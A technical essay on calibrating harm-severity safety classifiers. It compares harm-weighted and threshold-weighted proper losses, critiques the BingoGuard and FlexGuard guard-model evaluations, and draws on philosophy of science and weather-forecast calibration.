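Input weights put more emphasis on severe topics during training, but they don't raise the classifier's scores on them. An item with a 5% chance of severe harm still scores 0.05, so the overseer has to account for severity by applying a lower threshold, which is 1/51 for a severity of 50. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* multiplies the loss on every word of an answer by a severity weight. If a developer computes that weight from the patient's question alone, it likewise leaves the target probabilities of the answer's words unchanged.

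### Three or more classes

Another option is to make severity part of the label, so that the classifier gives separate scores for benign, mild and severe. Each true class can then have its own known weights. Caplin and colleagues derive the best scores for a classifier that treats each class as a separate yes/no question. Let W[k,y] be the weight on the error in the score for class y when the true class is k. Then

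q_y = p_y W[y,y] / Σ_k p_k W[k,y]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. For an item that is benign with probability 0.80, mild with 0.15 and severe with 0.05, one possible set of weights gives these scores:

| True class | Probability | Weight on "benign" score | Weight on "mild" score | Weight on "severe" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mild | 0.15 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
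| Severe | 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| **Best score** | | **0.20** | **0.37** | **0.72** |

The "severe" score, for example, is 0.05 × 50 / (0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 50) = 2.5/3.45. The three scores add up to 1.29, because each uses its own column of weights. If the weights depended only on the true class, all the columns would be the same and the scores would add up to 1.

An overseer who knows the weights can recover the original probabilities from the scores. In the "severe" column, benign and mild items have equal weight, so the fixed-weight inverse with w = 50 turns 0.72 back into 0.05. Putting 0.05 into the formula for the "mild" score leaves the probability of mild harm as the only unknown, and solving for it gives 0.15. A two-class classifier trained with weights of 5 and 50 on the same harmful items would give a single score of 0.80, from which the overseer could recover neither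 probability. Caplin and colleagues tested their correction only on a two-class problem, so only the proof supports it for three classes.

The classifier in *Safety Pretraining* is a simple case. It scores text from 0 to 5, and its training loss is multiplied by the same factor for every level above 0. At the minimum of the loss, this raises the predicted probability of each harmful level relative to "safe" by that factor and leaves the proportions among the harmful levels unchanged.

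A weight that also depends on the model's current prediction behaves very differently. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) proposes one for medical images, in which the weight is β when the model misses a serious condition, α when it raises a false alarm, and 1 for less serious errors. With only two classes, a β of 20 and an α of 2, training would push the score for an item with p = 0.2 up towards 0.83 while the score is below 0.5. Once the score passes 0.5, the weights change and training pushes it down towards 0.11, so it settles near 0.5. The same happens to every item with p between about 0.05 and 0.67. This would destroy calibration over most of the useful range, because even an overseer who knows α and β cannot tell these items apart.

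Using a separate score for each harm category avoids much of this problem. The developer of a classifier like Iris Content Guard could, for example, give positive examples a weight of 50 in the chemical-weapons score and 5 in the illegal-activities score. The weight would then be constant within each score, so the fixed-weight inverse would work for each one. The highest of the 14 scores would still mix probability with severity unless the developer corrected each score before comparing them.

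Even then, the weight might not be the only distortion. Categories such as fraud and illegal activities often overlap, so Ovalle and colleagues did not want to count a missing label as a negative. For each harmful record, they used at most one unrelated category as an explicit negative and left the other unlabelled categories out of the loss, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Leaving them out probably raises the scores for related categories on harmful items, and dividing by a category weight would not correct this.

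### Predicting probability and severity separately

A developer can also train separate outputs for p and m. They train the first on all examples with ordinary log loss, and the second only on harmful examples, for instance with squared error, which is lowest on average when the output equals the mean severity. The overseer then sees both values for each item, such as p = 0.05 and m = 50. The blocker can still use the rule pm > 1−p, and a review team can rank by pm. Anyone who wants the weighted score can calculate it from the two outputs, but they can't recover p and m from the weighted score alone.

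*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* develops this approach for general classification, estimating costs and probabilities separately. The main difficulty is that the examples with known costs are not representative of all examples. In the charity problem, only people who gave have a donation amount. In safety data, only harmful items have a severity, so the second output has few innocent-looking requests to learn from. Those requests have a small p, and decisions about them depend most on m.

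If severity comes in levels, the second output can be a probability for each level. Suppose the overseer assigns costs of 1, 5, 20 and 100 to four levels, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Then m is 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 5 = 10. Half of this comes from the most severe level, so a small error in its probability changes m a lot. A classifier can therefore pick the right level most of the time and still get m wrong. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports 85% accuracy for a model that grades unsafe question-and-answer pairs from minor to severe, but a model could reach that accuracy with badly wrong probabilities for the rarest level.

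The order of classification and severity grading also matters. *FlexGuard* (2026) points out that existing severity models grade an item only after classifying it as unsafe. If they classify with a threshold of 0.5, they never grade the severe item with p = 0.05, even though its expected harm is 2.5 times that of a false alarm.

### How BingoGuard grades severity

BingoGuard is the most detailed published attempt to add severity levels to a guard model. Yin and colleagues define 11 harmful topics and, for each, a benign level 0 and four levels of increasing harm. The level depends on seven aspects of the answer, including whether it discusses, instructs or endorses, and whether it targets individuals or groups. For privacy invasion, level 1 is educational discussion of data leaks, level 2 is general information about hacking, level 3 is detailed instructions for attacking someone's personal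 information, and level 4 is actionable instructions that might affect public order.

Uncertainty about whether a text is harmful also lowers these severity levels, because the guidelines tell annotators to grade an answer with several possible interpretations by the least severe one. The guidelines' example is a text about "coke" that could mean cocaine or Coca-Cola. An overseer who multiplied the level by p would therefore count the same uncertainty twice.

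To get enough training answers at each level, Yin and colleagues first had language models rewrite harmful answers at the four levels, and people kept the rewrites that matched the intended level, leaving 273 to 502 per level. They then fine-tuned separate generators for the different levels and labeled each new answer with the level of the generator that wrote it. The training set has 35,575 examples for classifying requests, 16,722 for classifying answers and 2,600 for grading severity. People checked the grades of all 988 answers in the test set. On a sample of 200, at least three annotators graded each answer, with moderate to substantial agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

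The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, learns by ordinary fine-tuning to answer one prompt with "safe" or "unsafe" and another with a severity level from 0 to 4. The loss is not weighted by severity. This is a two-output design, although the severity prompt needs the topic as an input.

| Model | Level 1 detected | Level 2 detected | Level 3 detected | Level 4 detected | All detected | Severity F1 |
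|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% | 54.3 |

(GPT-4o got its severity score with five worked examples in its prompt.) BingoGuard's figure for level 1 is low partly because Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of the safe/unsafe training. Including them hurt performance on other benchmarks, whose policies may count such answers as safe. The test set counts them as harmful, so "unsafe" means slightly different things in training and testing.

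The paper's ablation doesn't support the claim in its abstract that training on severity levels significantly improves the detection of harmful answers. Removing the severity task lowered detection on the test set from 79.2% to 78.9% and raised the average F1 on public benchmarks from 84.1 to 84.5. Training on detection did improve severity grading, with an F1 of 78.4 for the full model and 69.3 for a model trained only to grade severity.

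Yin and colleagues did not test calibration. They report no ECE or reliability diagram, and neither would have been useful on their test set because it contains no benign answers. They plot the average probability of "unsafe" at each severity level, and call BingoGuard "more calibrated" because its average rises steadily with severity, while those of two other guard models do not. But a calibrated probability of harm need not rise with severity. For example, a swear word can be certain to break a profanity policy and still be a minor harm.

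BingoGuard's average "unsafe" probabilities are above 0.9 at every severity level, but the plot presumably includes only the answers that the model flagged. The model called about 81% of level 1 answers safe, and even if each of those had an "unsafe" probability of 0.5, the average for level 1 could not be higher than about 0.6. A comparison of answers to the same request is also less favourable to BingoGuard. For 279 requests with several answers of different severity, its probabilities failed to match the order of severity 80 times, compared with 56 times for LlamaGuard3.

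The severity output could still be the better source of m if a developer used the probabilities of all five levels instead of the single level the model generates. These probabilities would first need correcting, because the model will have learned the mix of levels in the severity examples. Level 4 makes up 637 of those 2,600 examples, about a quarter, which is surely far more than in ordinary traffic.

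## Losses that stress costly errors and still reward true probabilities

A harm weight makes harmful labels count more than benign ones, which moves the score that minimizes expected loss away from the true probability. A developer can instead give some action thresholds more weight than others. This changes the penalty for missing the true probability, but reporting it still minimizes expected loss.

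### One loss for each cost ratio

Suppose an overseer blocks an item when its score q is above a threshold c. A false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1−c, so the two losses add to one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the losses are 20/21 for a miss and 1/21 for a false alarm, and the best threshold is 1/21. The number c therefore gives both the ratio of the two losses and the best threshold. The threshold loss for c is c if the item is benign and q > c, 1−c if the item is harmful and q ≤ c, and zero otherwise.

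Now imagine many overseers, with thresholds spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and let w(c) be the importance that the developer gives to those with threshold c. Everyone with a threshold below q blocks a benign item that scores q, and everyone else lets through a harmful item with that score. Adding up their losses gives

L₀(q) = ∫₀^q c w(c) dc for a benign item

L₁(q) = ∫_q^1 (1−c) w(c) dc for a harmful item

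Any non-negative w gives a proper loss, and essentially every proper loss has this form for some w. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) use this result to design training losses in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. They credit an early version of it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and the most general version to Schervish in 1989.

With w(c) = 2, the integrals are q² and (1−q)², so squared error weights all thresholds equally. With w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)), they are −ln(1−q) and −ln q, which is log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms the log loss result numerically, reproducing a difference in log score to four decimal places from the losses at each threshold.

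The weight that log loss puts on a decision threshold grows without limit as the threshold nears 0 or 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that this weight is uniform on the log-odds scale. Cost ratios from 1 to 10 therefore get as much weight as those from 10 to 100, whereas squared error puts only 9% of its weight on thresholds where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Ordinary log loss already puts considerable weight on the low thresholds that matter for severe harms.

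The mixture also explains why the true probability p is the best score to report. Suppose p is 0.05 and the classifier reports 0.15. An overseer with a threshold of 0.10 wrongly blocks the item, at an average extra loss of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Overseers with thresholds of 0.01 or 0.50 still make the right decision. Reid and Williamson (2009) show in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* that, in general, the extra loss is |c − p| if the threshold c lies between p and the reported score q, and zero otherwise. If the classifier reports p, no threshold lies between the two, so every overseer decides correctly, however much weight the developer gives each one.

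### A loss that stresses low thresholds

Suppose the developer expects most overseers to treat misses as worse than false alarms, and chooses w(c) = 12(1−c)². This puts 25% of the weight on thresholds below 1/11, compared with 9% for squared error. Buja and colleagues plot the same loss, up to a constant factor, as one tailored to a threshold of 0.25. The integrals are

L₀(q) = 6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴

L₁(q) = 3(1−q)⁴

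For an item with true probability p, the expected loss is

L(q) = 3p(1−q)⁴ + (1−p)(6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴)

and its derivative is

L′(q) = −12p(1−q)³ + 12(1−p)q(1−q)² = 12(1−q)²(q − p)

This derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is between p and 1, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. For any loss built this way, the derivative of the expected loss is w(q)(q − p). The threshold weight w(q) changes how steep the expected loss is but cannot move its minimum. For an item with p = 0.2, the expected losses are as follows.

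| Loss | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.833 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.170 | **0.160** | 0.250 | 0.561 |
| Threshold weight 12(1−c)² | 0.436 | **0.390** | 0.588 | 0.788 |
| Squared error with harm weight 20 | 3.248 | 2.592 | 1.200 | **0.667** |

The first two losses are lowest when the reported probability is the true one, and the third is lowest at 0.833. The threshold weight changes the relative penalties for different errors. Reporting 0.15 when the truth is 0.05 adds 0.047 to the expected loss, while reporting 0.95 when the truth is 0.85 adds only 0.00045. Squared error adds 0.01 in both cases.

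The condition from Shuford et al. gives a quick test for other losses. For a loss to be proper, the ratios L₀′(q)/q and −L₁′(q)/(1−q) must both equal w(q) for every q. For squared error with a harm weight of 20, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 40, so the loss is not proper.

The shortcut of multiplying each item's squared error by w(q) also fails the test. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, warns that this does not give the proper loss. In the example, the product 12(1−q)²(y−q)² is zero for every item when q is 1, so a classifier could minimise it by calling everything certainly harmful.

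### How harm weights and threshold weights are related

A harm weight and a threshold weight are closer than the table suggests. The connection is the link function, which translates between probabilities and the scale on which a model produces its output. The usual link is the log-odds. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2010) study what happens when a developer combines a proper loss with a link. They give a formula for the reverse problem: given the losses ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ that a model incurs on benign and harmful items for an output v, which probability does v stand for? The answer is

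p = ℓ₀′(v) / (ℓ₀′(v) − ℓ₁′(v))

For log loss with a harm weight of 20, ℓ₀′(v) is 1/(1−v) and ℓ₁′(v) is −20/v. The formula then gives p = v/(v + 20(1−v)), which is the fixed-weight inverse again. If the developer treats the weighted score as an intermediate output and reports only the converted value, the whole procedure amounts to training with a proper loss. Its threshold weight is

w(c) = 20 / (c(1−c)(1+19c))

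This is the weight for log loss multiplied by 20/(1+19c), which falls from 20 near c = 0 to 1 near c = 1 and equals 10.5 at c = 1/21. A harm weight therefore stresses the thresholds its users care about. The miscalibration comes from reading the score as a probability without converting it.

### Weak gradients and the choice of link

Training adjusts a classifier in proportion to the gradient of its loss. If the output is a logit, the gradient for one item is, as Sharma notes,

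(q − y) w(q) q(1−q)

where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. For log loss the last three factors cancel, leaving q − y. A harmful item with a score of 0.01 then has a gradient of −0.99, which pushes its score up strongly. With the weight 12(1−c)², the gradient is only −0.12. At a score of 0.001 it is −0.012. This is an awkward property for a safety classifier, because the harmful items that it misses most confidently have the least influence on training.

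The same loss also fails to be convex. A loss is convex in the logit if its slope never decreases as the logit rises, so a linear model trained with it cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The example meets Buja and colleagues' conditions for convexity for both labels only while the score is between 0.2 and 0.4. They also show that ordinary squared error is not convex with a logit output. Non-convexity matters most for small linear probes, since training a deep network is non-convex with any of these losses, but weak gradients can slow the training of both.

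A different link can repair the gradient. Buja and colleagues define the canonical link as the one whose slope equals w, and with it the gradient is q − y again and the loss is always convex. For log loss this is the familiar log-odds. For the example it is

v = 4 − 4(1−q)³

which runs only from 0 to 4. A network's raw output can be any number, so the developer would have to force it into that range. Other links don't get around the problem. Reid and Williamson show that if w falls to zero at both ends, a link that makes the loss convex must have a bounded range, and their conditions imply the same for any w that stays finite.

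Log loss with a harm weight of 20 avoids both problems because it is convex in the logit and its gradient is close to −20 on a harmful item that the classifier confidently misses. A developer who wants to stress low thresholds may therefore find it easier to train with the ordinary harm weight and build the conversion into the output than to use a polynomial loss like the one above. This approach relies on the same conditions as the inverse, most importantly that training has produced the expected shift.

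### When the emphasis makes a difference

If a model can represent the true probability of every item, and has enough data to find it, all strictly proper losses lead to the same classifier. Reid and Williamson conclude that the choice among them matters only when the model is too restricted to fit everywhere. Even then, no choice is best for all problems. When they fit a one-parameter model to two artificial problems, the weight 1/(1−c) gave fewer errors than 1/c on the first (30% against 36%) but slightly more on the second (42.1% against 41.7%).

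Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on 724 medical records from a diabetes dataset. They split the records at random 400 times, fitting ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a linear model with a tailored loss on the other half. The tailored loss was centred on c = 0.9, where false alarms are nine times as bad as misses. The paper gives three settings for this loss, all with the same centre. The tailored loss did significantly better at c = 0.95, had a borderline significant advantage at 0.9, and did slightly worse at 0.5. They expect flexible models to gain less from tailoring than linear ones.

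Sharma's experiments also show gains, but even smaller ones. They use simulated data with known probabilities and three groups of decision makers, who favour low, middling and high thresholds. One tailored loss weights each threshold by the average of the three groups' preferences. Another, which Sharma calls the envelope loss, uses the preference of whichever group cares most about that threshold. Both give every threshold at least a minimum weight, so they still reward accurate probabilities over the full range. The table shows the average extra cost of decisions for the worst-served group, multiplied by 1,000.

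| Training loss | Model can fit the truth | Model cannot fit the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.268 | 17.70 |
| Squared error | 0.324 | 16.97 |
| Average of preferences | 0.321 | 16.96 |
| Envelope loss | 0.302 | 16.98 |

When the model could fit the truth, log loss had the lowest average extra cost. When it could not, the other three losses reduced the extra cost by about 4%, and the tailored losses did not noticeably improve on plain squared error. The poor fit raised the extra cost more than fiftyfold. A developer whose classifier is too simple would probably gain more from a better model than from a better loss, although the evidence comes from only two simulated problems and a linear model.

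Tailoring can also be too narrow. As the weight concentrates on a single threshold such as 1/21, the mixture approaches the threshold loss for c = 1/21. That loss is flat except for one jump, so it provides no gradient for training. It also doesn't distinguish a score of 0.06 from one of 0.99, since both lead the overseer to block the item, so it is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

The overseer can't tell from these scores how severe a harm would be. The function w depends on c, not on the item, so a possible insult and a possible weapons recipe with the same p have the same expected loss and the same best score. A developer could use a different w for each topic, stressing thresholds near 1/51 for weapons and near 1/2 for insults. The best score would still be p, as with input-only weights, so the overseer would still need to know the severity to choose a threshold.

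### Comparing classifiers over a range of cost ratios

An evaluator can also grade a finished classifier with these threshold losses by plotting its average loss against c. Forecasters call this plot a Murphy diagram. The area under the curve is half the Brier score, and weighting the curve by 1/(c(1−c)) before taking the area gives the log loss.

The plot is most useful when overseers disagree about the exact cost ratio but agree on a range. Suppose they all think a miss is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so c is between 1/51 and 1/11. Two new classifiers, D and E, score the 10,000 conversations of the running example. D matches the calibrated classifier A except that it gives groups 4 and 5 the same score, 0.467. E matches A except that it gives groups 1, 2 and 3 the same score, 0.003. D and E are both calibrated. The table shows their total costs, counting each false alarm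 as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Action threshold | Total for D | Total for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 1,065 | 1,580 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 615 | 680 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 380 | 380 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 100 | 70 |

E has a better Brier score than D, 0.0059 against 0.0066, because it does better at high thresholds, but none of these overseers would use those thresholds. Within the range they would use, D is never worse than E, and it is better across most of that range because it can pick out the 250 conversations in group 3 for blocking.

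Flores, Schiff and colleagues derive a simple way to average over such a range. If a and b are its ends, the evaluator moves every score below a up to a and every score above b down to b, an operation called clipping. The average threshold loss is then

[mean of (y − clip(q))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b−a))

(The paper's version leaves out the 2, which does not affect comparisons over the same range.) For thresholds between 1/51 and 1/11, this gives 0.0030 for D and 0.0033 for E, the reverse of their ranking by Brier score.

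They found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer risk, where guidelines disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had modified to use an internal threshold of 2%. The modified model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the best clipped score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

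That result is a good reason to choose the modified model for treatment decisions, but not for estimating how many patients will develop cancer. Clipping removes the penalty for any error that stays outside the range. With an upper limit of 1/11, a classifier could give group 4 a score of 0.95 instead of 0.30 without increasing its loss. An auditor who adds up scores to count harmful conversations therefore also needs the full Brier score or log loss.

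Evaluators rarely use either kind of measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and fewer than 15% of those with binary classifiers reported a proper score. Accuracy, which corresponds to the single threshold c = 0.5, was the most common measure at two of the three conferences. In work on clinical classifiers, Flores and colleagues extend the approach to uncertain prevalence by averaging a cost-adjusted log score over the range of prevalences a hospital might see. A safety team could do the same if it expected the share of harmful traffic to change.

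*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies threshold-weighted scores to multi-step AI agents. At each step the agent reports the probability that its task will eventually succeed, and the evaluator adds up the scores, by default giving early steps more weight. One of the paper's three scores has a threshold weight proportional to c(1−c)³, which is largest at c = 0.25. In the experiments, recalibrating the probabilities could change these scores substantially while measures of ranking stayed almost the same. An evaluator could use the same method to grade a safety monitor that updates its probability of harm after each of an agent's actions.

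## Whether estimating probability and choosing an action should be kept apart

A developer who trains with a proper loss, even one tailored to low thresholds, gets a probability and leaves the choice of action to whoever uses it. A harm weight moves part of that choice into training. Keeping estimation separate from the choice of action is usually better when a classifier has several users or when the harm from each type of error may change. But a small classifier with a single user can make better decisions if its training takes those harms into account.

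### One probability for several users

Suppose three teams use the same safety classifier. For a chat service for adults, a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm. For a homework helper for children, it is 20 times as bad. The third team only counts harmful conversations for a yearly report. If the scores are calibrated, the first two teams can set thresholds of 1/6 and 1/21, and the third can add up the scores to estimate its count.

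Now suppose the developer ships a classifier that outputs only "block" or "allow", based on the children's ratio of 20. In the running example of 10,000 conversations, it blocks group 3, where 6% of the 250 conversations are harmful. The adult service would accept 75 false alarms to catch those 15 harmful conversations, but the classifier raises 235. The third team sees 400 blocked conversations, when only 100 are harmful. A single team has the same problem when its ratio changes, because it needs a new model, whereas with a calibrated score it could just move the threshold.

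Keeping probability estimates separate from decisions also makes a classifier easier to check. If a developer says that 5% of a group of conversations are harmful, an auditor can check this by labeling a sample. A severity-weighted score is consistent with any frequency of harm between 0 and 1 if the developer can choose the average severity to fit. Unless the developer commits to the severities in advance, no sample can prove the score wrong. An overseer who mistakes the score for a probability may also weight it by severity a second time.

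### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting hypotheses

Philosophers of science debated the same division of labour in the 1950s. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot leave values to other people, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" accepts or rejects hypotheses in this sense, using a standard of evidence its developer chose.

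Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. Suppose the chance of live virus is 1%, and using a bad dose is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a good one for the child, but only 20 times as bad for the monkey. Then the veterinarian should inoculate and the physician should not. Both can use the 1% estimate to decide, but any single verdict on whether to accept the batch would be wrong for one of them.

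Jeffrey argued that a scientist who applies the strictest standard anyone needs will give the wrong answer to everyone whose standard is less strict. A developer who sets the harm weight to satisfy the most cautious customer has the same problem. Jeffrey allowed that the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. For a classifier, that would mean a separate model or threshold for each customer.

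Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He wrote that determining that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so this step also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He insisted only that they could not make the view that scientists accept hypotheses tenable.

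Rudner's point also applies to classifiers in practice. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 conversations that score 0.01 and finds that 10 are harmful. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. This estimate is precise enough for an overseer with a threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%), because the whole range is below it, but not for one with a threshold of 1/101 (about 1%), which falls inside the range. So the developer cannot decide when to stop labelling without considering how bad different errors would be for whoever uses the score. Publishing the counts along with the score leaves some of this judgment to the overseer, in the spirit of Jeffrey's proposal, but the developer still has to choose how much labelling to pay for.

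In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Even if the repair succeeds, it does little to justify harm weights. A harm weight of 20 multiplies the odds by 20 for every user, whereas values that affect how carefully a developer measures a probability do not shift the estimate in any particular direction.

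### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Forecasters who report only probabilities may still let the consequences they face for errors affect those probabilities. For example, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the Weather Channel, an American television and web service, with the actual weather at 42 places over 14 months. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those days.

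Nate Silver calls this bias deliberate in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In a passage that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), he explains that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose of the Weather Channel told him that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". Unpredicted rain was therefore worse for the channel than a false alarm.

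But the errors do not look like the effect of a single weight. Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. Reporting 20% when the true chance is 5.5% multiplies the odds by about 4.3. If the channel had applied that factor to every forecast, it would have rained only 19% of the time when the forecast was 50%.

They suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists edited the probabilities only indirectly, by changing a verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new description. The software classed any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. According to a footnote in the conference version of Bickel and Kim's paper, this account comes from correspondence with Rose, whom Silver also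 quotes. Both causes may have played a part, so although the numbers were certainly inflated, we can't be sure that the unequal consequences of forecast errors were the reason.

The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. From April to September, the channel's next-day forecasts were too high by 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier study. From October to March, the average error rose from 1.4 points to 3.2. The two studies used different weather stations, which may explain some of the difference.

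Whatever caused the bias, it misled people whose priorities differed from the channel's. Someone who thinks getting wet is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella should take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. In the earlier period, a forecast of 20% would have led this person to carry an umbrella when the chance was only 5.5%.

### When the policy changes

A platform can also change what it counts as harmful. *FlexGuard*, published in 2026 at the computational linguistics conference ACL, tests guard models under three moderation policies. Its benchmark has 2,000 requests and 2,000 answers, each graded benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows low ones, and the loose policy allows moderate ones as well. For guards that output a probability of "unsafe", the researchers used other labelled items to choose a threshold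 for each policy.

The table gives F1 on the requests. The first row is the score for flagging everything, which follows from the benchmark's mix, where half the items are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four levels.

| Guard | Output | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | none | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | probability of "unsafe" | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
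| WildGuard | probability of "unsafe" | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | probability of "unsafe" | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | severity level | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| FlexGuard | severity score from 0 to 100 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

*FlexGuard* presents Qwen3Guard's drop from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one as a sign of brittleness. Much of the drop could reflect the share of harmful items, which falls from 50% to 25%. Qwen3Guard beats a classifier that flags everything by 16 points under the strict policy and by 27 under the loose one. LlamaGuard3's score under the strict policy equals the score for flagging everything, so its threshold was probably so low that it flagged nearly every request.

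Comparing guards under the same policy is more informative. FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 1 point under the strict policy, 8 under the moderate one and 11 under the loose one. The paper also reports results for FlexGuard's base model trained on safe/unsafe labels alone, again with a threshold chosen for each policy. That version averaged 64.3 on requests, compared with 81.8 for the full system, which learned from severity scores.

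These results partly support separation, because a single model served three policies without retraining. Even with fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, taken from the grading rules, FlexGuard averaged 80.3. But the results also show a limit of using a probability p. An overseer can move the threshold on p when the relative harm of missed detections and false alarms changes, but a change in the definition of harm changes p itself. A request that is certainly a mild insult has a p of 1 under the strict policy and 0 under the loose one. A classifier trained on the strict policy should give that request the same score as one that is certainly for a weapons recipe, so no threshold could separate the two.

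A classifier that gives a probability for each severity level would handle both kinds of change. Suppose its probabilities for a request are 0.30 for benign, 0.40 for low, 0.20 for moderate, 0.08 for high and 0.02 for extreme. The probability of harm is 0.70 under the strict policy, 0.30 under the moderate one and 0.10 under the loose one, and each platform can weight errors as it chooses.

FlexGuard's single score cannot be used this way. A score of 60 describes how severe a request is, not a 60% chance of harm. The paper calls the score "calibrated" because the training scores agree with existing safe/unsafe labels. A language model graded each example from 0 to 100, and the researchers then rescaled the grades to 0–40 for safe examples and 40–100 for unsafe ones.

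The training reward also hides unlikely but severe harms. It falls in proportion to the absolute difference between FlexGuard's score and the training score, so the expected reward is highest when FlexGuard gives the median training score rather than the mean. Suppose that among requests the model can't distinguish, 80% have a training score of 5 and 20% have a score of 90. The best score for all of them is 5, even though there is a one-in-five chance of serious harm.

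### The case for training on costs

The argument against separating the two steps starts from limited data. In a conference tutorial, Cherkassky (2007) repeats the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's 1995 advice not to solve a problem by first solving a more general and harder one. An automatic blocker with a cost ratio of 20 only has to determine whether p is above 1/21. It blocks a conversation whether p is 0.30 or 0.80, so a model that uses its limited capacity to distinguish these values may do worse near that threshold.

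Decision-focused learning applies this advice to training by using a loss that measures the quality of the decisions that follow from a model's predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, contrasts it with prediction-focused learning, which trains a model to predict accurately without regard to those decisions.

Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, which shares the survey's main title, gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions, described by a single number x. A least-squares fit predicts the costs well overall but puts the switch between routes at x = 4, when it should be at about x = 1. Another fit predicts the costs less accurately but puts the switch in the right place, so a traveller who follows it makes nearly optimal choices. Liu adds that the most useful new data would come from near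 x = 1, since the right choice is already clear when x is above 4. By the same reasoning, a developer with one known threshold should label more conversations with p close to it.

A loss based on decisions often provides no useful gradient for training, just like the threshold loss for a single cost ratio. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022) addresses this by learning a smoother substitute for the decision loss around each training example. Harm-weighted log loss is a much simpler substitute and has a useful gradient for every item.

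Liu explains that training on a decision loss also discards much of the information in the data. This helps to focus a model that cannot fit the truth, but it slows learning in a model that can. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the approaches by regret, the extra loss from a decision compared with the best possible one. If some model in the chosen family matches the truth and the sample is large, estimating first gives lower regret than choosing the model by the loss from its decisions. This holds for the whole distribution of regret, so large regrets are less likely too. If no model in the family matches the truth, the order reverses.

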